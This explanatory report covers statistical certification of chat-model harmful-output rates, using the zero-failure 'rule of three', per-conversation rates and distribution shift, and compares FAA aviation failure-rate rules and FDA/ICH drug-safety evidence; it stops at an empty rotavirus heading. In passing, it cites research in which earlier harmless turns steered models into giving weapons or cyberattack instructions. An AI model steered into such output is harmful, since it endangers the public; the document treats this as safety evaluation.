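# Statistical certification of harmful-output rates for conversational language models

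## What is being certified: harmful responses, their rate and sign-off

Statistical certification of a chat model means randomly sampling its conversations, labelling each one harmful or harmless, and using the labels to calculate a limit on how often the model produces harmful output. A developer may want such a limit before releasing a model, and a regulator may want to require one. The basic calculation is short, and medical researchers already use it when no cases of a suspected side effect appear in a drug trial. Interpreting the limit is harder, because its meaning depends on which responses count as harmful, what unit is counted, and whose conversations the sample represents.

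A chat model is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, that replies to typed messages. It builds each reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text used to compute the next step. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure formally and note that repeating a prompt generally produces different replies. One harmless reply is therefore weak evidence that the next reply to the same prompt will be harmless. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours the most likely tokens. Testing one model on one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful replies at a temperature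 of 0.7 and four at 1.0. If a developer raises the temperature after testing, the released model is statistically different from the one tested.

A model's replies also depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so the same question can get a different answer at the tenth turn than it would as the opening message. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation as a sequence of user queries, each of which the model answers with all the previous queries and replies as input.

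Users write whatever they like to a conversational model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. These categories are broad: practical guidance could include both a question about bread and a question about a child's dose of medicine. Such a coarse summary is little help to a tester looking for a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, since the failure may be in the remaining fifth or in an unusual part of a common topic.

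### Harmful according to whom

A harmful response is a model output that a stated judge classes as harmful under a written policy. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) or another language model. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and their mathematics requires only that it return 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. This does not ensure that the labels are correct, and mislabelled responses can badly distort a very low rate.

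Policies differ a good deal in what they cover. Wang and colleagues study responses they call catastrophic, such as usable instructions for explosives, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their judge returns 1 only if a response reveals the particular dangerous objective under test. A reply that helped someone run a financial scam could count as harmless under that rule, but Nazeri and colleagues list scams among their examples of undesired output. Rates computed under the two policies would not be comparable, even for the same model.

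Nazeri and colleagues require that once part of a reply is harmful, the whole reply counts as harmful whatever text follows, so adding an apology after a dangerous passage doesn't change the result. A policy may also combine harms of different severity. If it puts insults and weapons instructions in one category, and insults are much more common, the resulting rate is mostly a rate of insults. An approving body that worries mainly about weapons would do better to ask for a separate policy and rate for them.

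### Response, conversation, user, day

Defining a rate also requires choosing the unit to count. Nazeri and colleagues ask how likely a single response to a fixed prompt is to be harmful. Wang and colleagues ask how likely a conversation with a set number of turns is to contain at least one harmful response. The conversation is the more useful unit for release decisions because it is closer to what a user experiences. The harmful-output rate is therefore the probability that a conversation drawn from a stated distribution contains at least one harmful response. The distribution specifies which conversations can occur and how probable each one is.

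The unit matters because small probabilities accumulate. Suppose every response has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. The probability that all T responses in a conversation are harmless is (1 − p)^T, so the probability of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 1 in 1,000 in a ten-turn conversation and about 1 in 200 in a fifty-turn conversation. A developer and a critic could therefore quote rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200 for the same model, the first per response and the second per fifty-turn conversation.

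The assumption of independence is convenient and, for chat models, usually wrong. The exact expression replaces p with a separate probability for each turn. Write h₁ for the probability that the first response is harmful, h₂ for the probability that the second is harmful given that the first was not, and so on. The rate for the conversation is then

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T),

which reduces to the simpler formula only when all the h's are equal. Accumulated context gives them every reason to differ. In their case studies, Wang and colleagues found that earlier turns sometimes supplied context that led to a harmful response later, and that harmless queries along the way could make a refusal less likely. Take a hypothetical model whose h is 1 in 100,000 at the first turn and 1 in 1,000 by the tenth. A tester who measured opening messages only, then applied the simple formula, would report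 about 1 in 10,000 for a ten-turn conversation. The last turn alone contributes roughly ten times that.

Clustering causes an error in the other direction. Suppose that 1 response in 10,000 is harmful on average and every conversation has ten responses. If harmful responses never share a conversation, 1 conversation in 1,000 contains one. If all ten responses in an affected conversation are harmful, the figure is 1 in 10,000. The average rate per response is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the conversation rate on its own. Sampling whole conversations and treating each as a single trial solves this, because dependence between responses in the same conversation then doesn't invalidate the estimate.

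The same calculation applies to individual users, with the same weakness. At a rate of 1 in a million conversations, a person who has 1,000 conversations has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving at least one harmful response. This assumes that the person's conversations resemble the average. Someone who asks about medication every evening may face a much higher risk, and someone who only corrects spreadsheets a much lower one. A service with enough conversations in a day is nearly certain to produce at least one harmful response, so the expected number of harmful responses is more useful than the probability of at least one.

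### Score, estimate, bound and decision

People who discuss the safety of a model often run together four statements that rest on different evidence.

A benchmark score such as "the model responded harmfully to 2 of our 500 test prompts" describes only those 500 prompts, unless they are a random sample from a larger population. Wang and colleagues illustrate how little a fixed list can cover. A benchmark of 20 conversations with five queries each can expose at most 20 distinct failures, while recombining the same 100 queries into sequences of five gives up to 100^5, or ten billion, possible conversations. Benchmarks are still useful for comparing two versions of a model or finding faults to repair.

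Estimating the rate requires random sampling. If a tester draws 10,000 conversations from a stated distribution and the judge marks two as harmful, the estimate for the entire distribution is 0.02%. Another sample would give a somewhat different estimate. The estimate is least helpful when the judge finds no harmful conversations. It is then exactly zero, but Nazeri and colleagues point out that the true probability for a model of this kind is rarely exactly zero.

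An upper bound is a limit computed from the sample so that, at a stated confidence, the true rate lies below it; a lower bound is a limit with the true rate above it. Wang and colleagues certified lower bounds as high as 70% for the worst model on distributions they had built to be deliberately provocative. A lower bound like that could be a good reason to withhold a model, but only an upper bound can help the case for releasing one.

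Either kind of bound becomes a certificate when its publisher states the distribution, judge, model version and confidence level for which it holds. These details are part of the claim, because "fewer than 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence" has no definite meaning unless the reader knows what the rate is measured over and which judge decided what counted as harmful.

Sign-off is the decision by an accountable person or body that a system may be released for a stated use. The approving body can set a target rate, the highest harmful-output rate it will accept, and compare the upper bound with it. Choosing the target takes judgment, and the body must also consider how severe the harms are, what benefits the model offers, and whether the test conversations resemble future ones. Two officials could therefore accept the same certificate as correct and reasonably disagree about the release.

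### The zero-failure rule

The simplest bound comes from a zero-failure test, in which the number of trials is fixed in advance and a model passes only if none of them fails. Here a trial is one conversation, and it fails if it contains at least one harmful response.

Let the true harmful-output rate be p, and let the tester draw n conversations independently from the same distribution. Each is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The tester now looks for the rate at which a clean run would be a 5% event:

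(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound. For any true rate above it, a run without failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives a simpler version. The right side becomes about −3.00, and for small p the left side is nearly −np, so p is about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. At 30 the exact bound is 9.5% and the approximation is 10%, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows.

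After 3,000 independent conversations without a failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.0998% on the harmful-output rate, and the rule of three gives 0.1%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers applied it to many samples, their bounds would lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this model is safe, or even that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. Calculating such a probability would require a prior view of how good such models tend to be. A model with a true rate of 1 in 500 would produce no harmful responses in 3,000 test conversations about once in 400 attempts, so a pass is strong evidence against that rate. But a model with a rate of 1 in 3,000 would pass about 37% of the time, so a model that passes may still go on to produce harmful responses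 regularly.

For other confidence levels, only the constant changes. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a general formula over the rule of three because researchers with small early trials may not want 95%. At 99% confidence the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.6, and 3,000 clean conversations support a bound of roughly 1 in 650. The result also depends on whether the bound is one-sided. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that also handles samples with failures, and split the permitted error equally between a lower and an upper limit. Their formula for a clean run therefore has 0.025 where the one above has 0.05, and at 95% confidence the same 3,000 conversations give a bound of about 1 in 810.

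The conditions in the derivation are easy to break by accident. Three thousand responses taken from 300 conversations are not 3,000 independent trials. Rerunning the test until it comes out clean also breaks the conditions. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 passes a single test only about one time in twenty, but it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 fresh attempts. The medical guide adds two questions for anyone who reads that a study found no adverse effects: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they follow for how long? Both questions apply to model testing too. A judge that misses harmful responses will produce clean runs, and so will test conversations that stop after two turns when real ones continue for thirty.

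### Small rates in a large service

One in 1,000 may sound strict. Whether it is depends on how much people use the model.

A service that handles 100 million conversations a day with a harmful-output rate of one in a million would have an expected 100 harmful conversations a day, or 36,500 a year. If the only evidence is the bound from 3,000 clean conversations, the rate could be almost 1,000 times higher, which would mean nearly 100,000 harmful conversations a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million by the same method takes about three million conversations without a failure.

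The volume in this example is invented but plausible. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The available figure for daily traffic is older. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when the service had some 700 million weekly users. Even if every conversation ran to 25 messages, that would make 100 million conversations a day. Whether 100 harmful ones among them would be tolerable depends on which harm the policy covers, since working weapons instructions are far more serious than rude replies.

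More testing can lower the bound, at extra expense, but the bound may still not apply to the people who will use the model. The derivation holds for the test distribution, from which the tester drew the sample. After release, conversations come from the usage distribution, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, and nobody has observed it before release. It can also change after release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using the service for a broader range of tasks over time, while the user base grows more diverse. A developer can therefore have a correct certificate for one set of conversations while preparing to release the model into a different set. Can such a bound justify sign-off when the usage distribution is unknown?

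## Failure-rate targets in aviation and the evidence regulators accept

Aviation regulators set some failure-rate limits so low that nobody could confirm them by flying an aircraft and counting failures. They also approve equipment for emergencies whose frequency nobody can estimate. Anyone who wants to certify a chat model faces similar problems. Aviation regulators rely on calculated rates less than outsiders tend to assume.

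In the United States, the central rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers equipment and systems on transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains one way to comply in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular replaced a 1988 version and accompanied the FAA's revision of the rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. The FAA still listed it as active in March 2026. The circular doesn't have the force of law, and manufacturers may propose other methods.

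### Severity classes and their limits

The FAA sets limits on the probability of failure conditions. A failure condition, such as the loss of all electrical power, is a state that results from one or more failures or errors and affects the airplane or the people in or near it. The manufacturer assigns each condition to one of five classes according to the severity of its effects, and the allowed probability falls as severity rises.

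| Class | Typical effects | Allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some physical discomfort | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
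| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The FAA defines each verbal term by how often the event should occur in service. An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects during the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times across all of them. A remote condition may occur several times across a number of them, though not on each airplane.

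The numbers fit these descriptions fairly well. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 90,000 hours before retirement would fly 90 million hours in total. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has an expected 0.09 occurrences over the life of that fleet. At 10⁻⁷ the expected number is 9, and at 10⁻⁵ it is 900, or 0.9 per airplane.

"Average probability per flight hour" is the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. Manufacturers normally calculate the probability for a typical flight and divide it by the length of that flight. The FAA makes an exception for conditions that matter only in one phase, such as landing, because dividing by the length of a long flight would understate the risk. For these conditions, the manufacturer divides the probability per flight by one hour, however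 long the flight lasts. On a ten-hour flight, this gives a figure ten times higher than the normal method.

The FAA also defines "on the order of". For a remote condition, it may accept a calculated value up to twice the limit, and for the two rarer categories, up to three times. A catastrophic condition calculated at 3 × 10⁻⁹ can therefore pass. The FAA allows this tolerance because data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. It may allow a larger factor case by case, since many features of the analysis can influence results this small.

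### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, and concluded that severe accidents from this cause should be rarer than

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

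That was a budget for all catastrophic failure conditions together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in its first circular on the subject, in 1982, and has kept the values since.

The 10⁻⁹ limit is less precise than it looks, because two of the inputs to its derivation are rough estimates and the third is an assumption that made the paperwork manageable. An airplane with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the original budget. The FAA states that the values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It defends them by citing the acceptable safety record of airplanes certified with fail-safe design and a combination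 of numerical and qualitative guidance. That record supports the method as a whole, but no comparable fleet flew under the same design rules with a different number, so the record can't be used to determine how much of the safety came from choosing 10⁻⁹.

### The rule against single failures

Under the fail-safe principle, designers must assume that any single element can fail during any flight, however improbable the failure, and must make sure that the failure isn't catastrophic. The FAA would therefore normally reject a design in which the failure of one valve could destroy the airplane, even if the manufacturer calculated that this would happen only once in 10¹² flight hours, a thousand times less often than the limit allows.

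One of the narrow exceptions covers a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude it would not happen. The FAA forbids using probabilistic methods to reach that conclusion.

A "single failure" also includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Suppose two computers each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour and the airplane can fly safely with either. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. If both draw on one power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁶ in an hour, the chance of losing both rises to about 10⁻⁶, which is 10,000 times higher. The very small probabilities in aviation come from multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, so an unnoticed dependence can make the estimates far too low.

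The 2024 rule set stricter requirements for latent failures, which go undetected when they occur. For example, if a backup system fails unnoticed, the airplane flies normally until the main system fails too. The FAA explained that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an airplane in which a latent failure and one further failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now remove such latent failures where practical and limit those that remain.

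### Reaching 10⁻⁹ without testing for it

By the rule of three, establishing a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, so manufacturers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which they can observe.

The work begins early in the design with a functional hazard assessment, a systematic review of what each function does and what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned. For a catastrophic condition, engineers then usually draw a fault tree, with the condition at the top and the combinations of failures that could produce it below. They assign failure rates to the components, preferably from the service history of similar parts in similar environments. They then multiply the probabilities within each combination and add the results to get the total probability of the condition.

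The FAA gives a worked example for a 2.5-hour flight. In one combination of failures, the first component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. The second fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and its failure can go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has already failed can reach 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a combined failure probability of up to 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. The second component's rate is equivalent to one failure in 250,000 hours, which an airline fleet can observe in ordinary service.

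The example has seven such combinations. Their combined probability is roughly 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the limit for a catastrophic condition, but the design doesn't comply with the rule on latent failures. That rule sets two further limits when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability of the hidden failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and in the combination above it is 1 in 250. Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less, and another combination exceeds that limit.

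The FAA describes three checks for independence between systems. Engineers examine each zone of the airplane for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They study outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, that could disable several systems at once. They also look for shared causes of failure, such as a specification mistake repeated in two supposedly separate channels.

A fault tree can still omit a combination of failures that no engineer thought of, and the calculated total then excludes that combination's probability, however high it is. The FAA warns that analysis starting from individual components typically identifies only their dominant modes of failure, and gives the example of an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to catch it. Working down from the catastrophic outcome can help find such cases, but does not guarantee finding them all.

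### What the numbers can't settle

The FAA considers a purely quantitative analysis generally insufficient to show that a failure condition is extremely improbable, because of the variability and uncertainty in the process. Meeting the numerical guidelines provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. If relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not outweigh that experience.

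Since at least 1988, when it issued *AC 25.1309-1A*, the FAA has used probability ranges to support engineering judgment and supplement qualitative analyses and tests.

For very simple and conventional installations, the FAA may accept experienced engineering judgment instead of a calculation, even for catastrophic failure conditions. That judgment is based on redundancy, isolation between channels and the reliability record of the technology. A manufacturer can also cite satisfactory service on other airplanes, but it must show that both the design and the operating conditions are closely similar, because a good record in different conditions is much weaker evidence.

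The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify the probability of errors by crews or maintenance staff. If safety depends on a pilot's response to a warning, the manufacturer instead consults pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists about whether the pilot will recognise the warning and can act in time. Complex situations may also require simulator or flight tests. If the action is reasonable and the workload acceptable, the manufacturer can assume in its analysis that the pilot will carry it out satisfactorily. Otherwise the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

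### Software and development assurance

Engineers can estimate how often pumps wear out by counting failures among many similar pumps. A programming mistake, however, is in every copy of the software from the first day and causes trouble when certain inputs arrive, so the failure rate depends on how people use the system. Installing a second computer with the same program doesn't help much, because the same inputs can make both fail.

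The FAA distinguishes errors from failures. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, and it may cause a failure but does not itself count as one. The FAA's method for calculating probabilities uses hardware failure rates and has no equivalent procedure for estimating the rate of programming mistakes.

Engineers can sometimes find design errors in simple systems by testing exhaustively. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system might enter, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Manufacturers may then use development assurance. The FAA defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, to an adequate level of confidence, that developers have identified and corrected errors so that the system meets its safety objectives.

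Developers write down all the requirements, including those needed to manage interactions with other systems. They validate that the requirements are complete and correct, then verify that the design meets them and keeps a malfunction in one place from spreading. The standards bodies SAE International and RTCA publish guidelines for this work. SAE's ARP4754 covers the airplane and its systems, and RTCA's DO-178C covers software.

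Software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe needs much more rigorous assurance than software that could only inconvenience passengers. Classifying software by severity doesn't require predicting every fault in the code. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complex, but its possible malfunctions are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Engineers can assess the consequences of each without knowing which line of code might cause it.

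The circular has no formula for converting a level of rigour in development assurance into a probability of failure. Two teams could follow the same process equally well and leave different numbers of mistakes. The argument for development assurance is that careful work removes errors and a fail-safe design limits the damage from those that remain. The in-service record of conventional aircraft software gives this argument some support, but that support is weaker for software that is very different from what came before.

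### When nobody knows the conditions of use

The risk from a failure can also depend on circumstances outside the system. Broken stall-warning equipment, for example, matters when the airplane comes close to a stall. A manufacturer who wants to multiply the probability of the equipment failing by the probability of a near-stall needs a figure for how often near-stalls happen.

Under the FAA's circular, a manufacturer should usually assign a probability of 1 to a discrete condition that the airplane is designed to handle, such as flying in cloud, even if the condition is rare. But the circular also lists accepted probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification, including 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for a rejected takeoff, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for the strongest gusts and turbulence in the design standard, and 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight for a fire in a cargo compartment.

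Several of the figures come from studies of real operations that the FAA commissioned from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, and they show that estimates of how often a flight condition occurs can be very uncertain. For a condition that requires a stall warning, the circular lists an older figure of 10⁻² per flight, which is 2,500 times higher than the Dutch figure of 4 × 10⁻⁶. For an actual stall, the two figures differ by a factor of 200. The results of a fault tree could therefore vary widely depending on which figure the manufacturer used.

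Other entries, including air temperatures below −70 °C and icing worse than the airplane's certification covers, are marked "no accepted standard data". A manufacturer must justify using a probability below 1 for these. Manufacturers may propose new conditions or different values if they have statistically valid data or supporting service experience, and the FAA asks them to get its agreement early. They must also account for any link between the condition and the failure. If extreme cold makes a part more likely to break, multiplying the probability of extreme cold by the part's overall probability of failure will understate the risk.

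The FAA also limits how far the rarity of a condition can make up for an unreliable safeguard. If a cargo fire-protection system failed to work on one flight in 1,000, an uncontrolled fire would occur on about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of flights, given the accepted probability of a cargo fire and assuming the two events are independent. That rate is so low mostly because fires are rare. The FAA therefore says that any single failure that disables a protection system without a backup should meet the criteria for a major failure condition in its own right.

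#### Equipment for evacuations

The FAA exempts the failure effects covered by certain rules on escape aids and emergency lighting from the probability requirements of section 25.1309(b). So many factors can lead to an evacuation that no one can determine the probability of the various scenarios, and the FAA has been unable to define suitable scenarios for a manufacturer to analyse. It instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations.

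A manufacturer can test whether an escape slide deploys or a light comes on without knowing how often passengers will need either. Such a test is narrower than the assessment required by section 25.1309(b), because it does not estimate how many people will be harmed in evacuations. The approach also depends on regulators knowing which features matter. The FAA says it has traditionally found this approach acceptable, and the circular contains no data comparing it with a probabilistic requirement.

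Certain brake failures have a similar exemption. The FAA considers their outcome and frequency indeterminate because they can occur in such varied circumstances. A separate rule requires that a single brake failure no more than double the distance the airplane rolls while stopping. Regulators can enforce that limit without knowing how often the brakes will fail or on which runway.

### Machine learning in late 2026

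Development assurance begins with requirements that engineers can trace through to the finished system. Machine learning makes this harder because a program learns much of its behaviour from data. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its first publication, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyses why existing standards cannot be reliably used to certify machine-learning systems.

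The committee's proposed standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, would give guidance on developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation for the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, a document on use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, should follow in June 2027.

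The FAA's own plan is its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported its release on 24 July 2024 and described it as a 31-page "living document" about how the FAA intends to develop assurance methods. The FAA appears not to have replaced this first version. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) noted that it contains no dates for AI milestones. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI and machine-learning applications with confidence.

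European rulemaking is further along, though unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the notice as proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation during 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments on the first notice closed in March and that, as of 10 September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second notice. In June, EASA also released a proposed third issue of its guidance, called a concept paper, and accepted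 comments on it until 12 August.

The proposals address unknown conditions of use with an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. EASA asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Its suggested questions for applicants include what the boundaries of that domain are and what the system should not be used for. It also asks whether the training and test data are representative, and how the operator will detect misuse or a change in the data after release.

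Declaring a domain only partly solves the problem of unknown use, because it specifies which conditions a system may meet but not how often each will occur. Two airlines could stay within the same domain and encounter very different mixtures of weather, airports and traffic, so a failure rate averaged over one airline's flights might not hold for the other. The domain's limits also have to be enforceable. Airlines have trained crews and approved procedures to keep flights within them, whereas the provider of a general chat service has much less control over what people type.

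Changes to a learned system or its surroundings reopen the question of whether it is safe enough. According to passages of the FAA roadmap quoted by the news site Unmanned Airspace, the FAA expects developers to consider the operating conditions the system will encounter throughout its life. If those conditions later move outside the original range, the FAA would handle the change through its programme for aircraft already in service. Data from service can reveal problems quickly, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often a developer can update the system.

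Large language models are at an even earlier stage. EASA listed them among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference in Cologne in September 2026.

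## Risk limits in medicine and the evidence regulators accept

Medical regulators approve a product for a stated use in a stated group of people, and they weigh its harms against its benefits to that group. A cancer drug that kills 1 patient in 200 could be worth approving if the disease would otherwise kill most of them, but no regulator would accept that death rate from a vaccine for healthy infants. Medical regulators have no counterpart to aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The numbers they do set usually specify how much evidence a company must collect, or limit one particular harm they already suspect.

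### What 1,500 patients can reveal

The nearest thing to a standard sample size comes from ICH, a body in which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. Its guideline *Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. ICH expects a company to have treated about 1,500 people in total, including those who took the drug only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 patients should take it for six months, and 100 for at least a year.

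The table applies the zero-failure rule to these groups. The last column gives the chance that a side effect affecting 1 patient in 1,000 would not appear in the group.

| Patients | Length of treatment | 95% upper bound if no patient has the side effect | Chance of missing a 1 in 1,000 side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Any | 0.20% | 22% |
| 600 | Six months | 0.50% | 55% |
| 300 | Six months | 0.99% | 74% |
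| 100 | One year | 2.95% | 90% |

ICH gives the last bound itself, rounded to 3%. It does not expect trials before approval to characterise side effects rarer than 1 in 1,000, and a side effect that occurs in 1 patient in 10,000 would go unseen among 1,500 patients about 86% of the time. If a side effect begins only after six months of treatment, it can appear only in patients who took the drug for longer than that, so the useful sample may be 100 people.

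One heart attack among 1,500 middle-aged patients may have nothing to do with the drug they took. This is why ICH values trials with a placebo group, where researchers can measure how often such events occur without the drug. Attributing harm is easier when testing a chat model, because the model produced every harmful response in the sample.

ICH calls for more patients than usual if animal studies or related drugs suggest a specific danger, or if the benefit is small or reaches only a fraction of the people treated, as with some preventive drugs for healthy people. It may accept fewer if the disease is rare. At the time of the guideline, Japan accepted 500 to 1,500 patients, and ICH attributed the lower figure to Japan's requirements for surveillance after approval. The standard therefore depends on what is practical for companies and what regulators expect to learn after approval, as well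 as on statistics.

### A numerical limit for diabetes drugs

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set a numerical limit on how much drugs for type 2 diabetes could raise the risk of heart disease. People with type 2 diabetes already have a raised risk, and some research suggested that drugs for lowering their blood sugar could raise it further. The FDA (2018) cited a pooled analysis of 42 trials that suggested a 43% increase in heart attacks with one of these drugs, rosiglitazone.

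The limit applied to a risk ratio, the rate of serious cardiovascular events among patients on the new drug divided by the rate in a control group. *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a non-binding FDA guidance document, recommended that companies show before approval that the upper bound of the ratio's two-sided 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper bound was between 1.3 and 1.8 and the benefits supported approval, the company would generally have to run a trial afterwards to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA did not treat an upper bound below 1.8 as sufficient, and gave the example that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even then.

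How tight such a bound can be depends on the number of events more than the number of patients. With two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√d, where d is the total number of events. Suppose the drug has no effect on risk and the company wants a 90% chance of excluding a ratio R. It needs about

d = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)²

events, which gives 122 for a ratio of 1.8 and 610 for 1.3. Novo Nordisk's trial of semaglutide before approval followed this arithmetic, with a plan to continue until at least 122 events had occurred among its 3,297 patients. Moving from 1.8 to 1.3 takes five times as many events, so the two-stage rule let a drug reach patients while the company was still collecting most of the evidence.

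A limit on a ratio allows more added harm to people who are already at high risk. At a ratio of 1.3, a patient whose yearly risk was 2% would face 2.6%, and one whose risk was 10% would face 13%. The FDA partly addressed this problem by asking companies to include older and sicker patients in their trials. Those patients also give the trials more events to analyze.

The rule greatly increased the evidence. The original applications for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin contained 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events, and the later trials recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621. By 2018 companies had completed eight such trials. None showed an increased risk of the standard combined outcome of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, and some showed a reduction. But one trial showed more hospital admissions for heart failure and another showed more amputations, harms that the tight bound on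 the combined outcome did not cover.

The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. When it announced a replacement, the FDA (2020) dropped the recommendation that every company rule out a specific degree of cardiovascular risk. The replacement draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (FDA, 2020), calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. It also sets minimums of 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over the age of 65, because these groups are vulnerable. Companies may still have to rule out a particular degree of risk if there is a specific concern. A later FDA draft on diabetes drugs still described the 2020 draft as unfinished.

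If no cases of a given side effect occur in 4,000 patient-years, the data support an upper bound on its risk of roughly 1 in 1,300 per year of treatment, assuming the risk stays constant. If no cases occur among 600 older patients, the bound for that group is weaker, at 1 in 200. The group minimums ensure that a good average can't come entirely from younger and healthier people, though the bounds within each group are much weaker than the overall bound. Companies knew what test their drugs would face and may have dropped riskier ones early, so the eight reassuring trials don't prove that the old rule was unnecessary.

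### Rotavirus vaccines and a 1 in 10,000 harm

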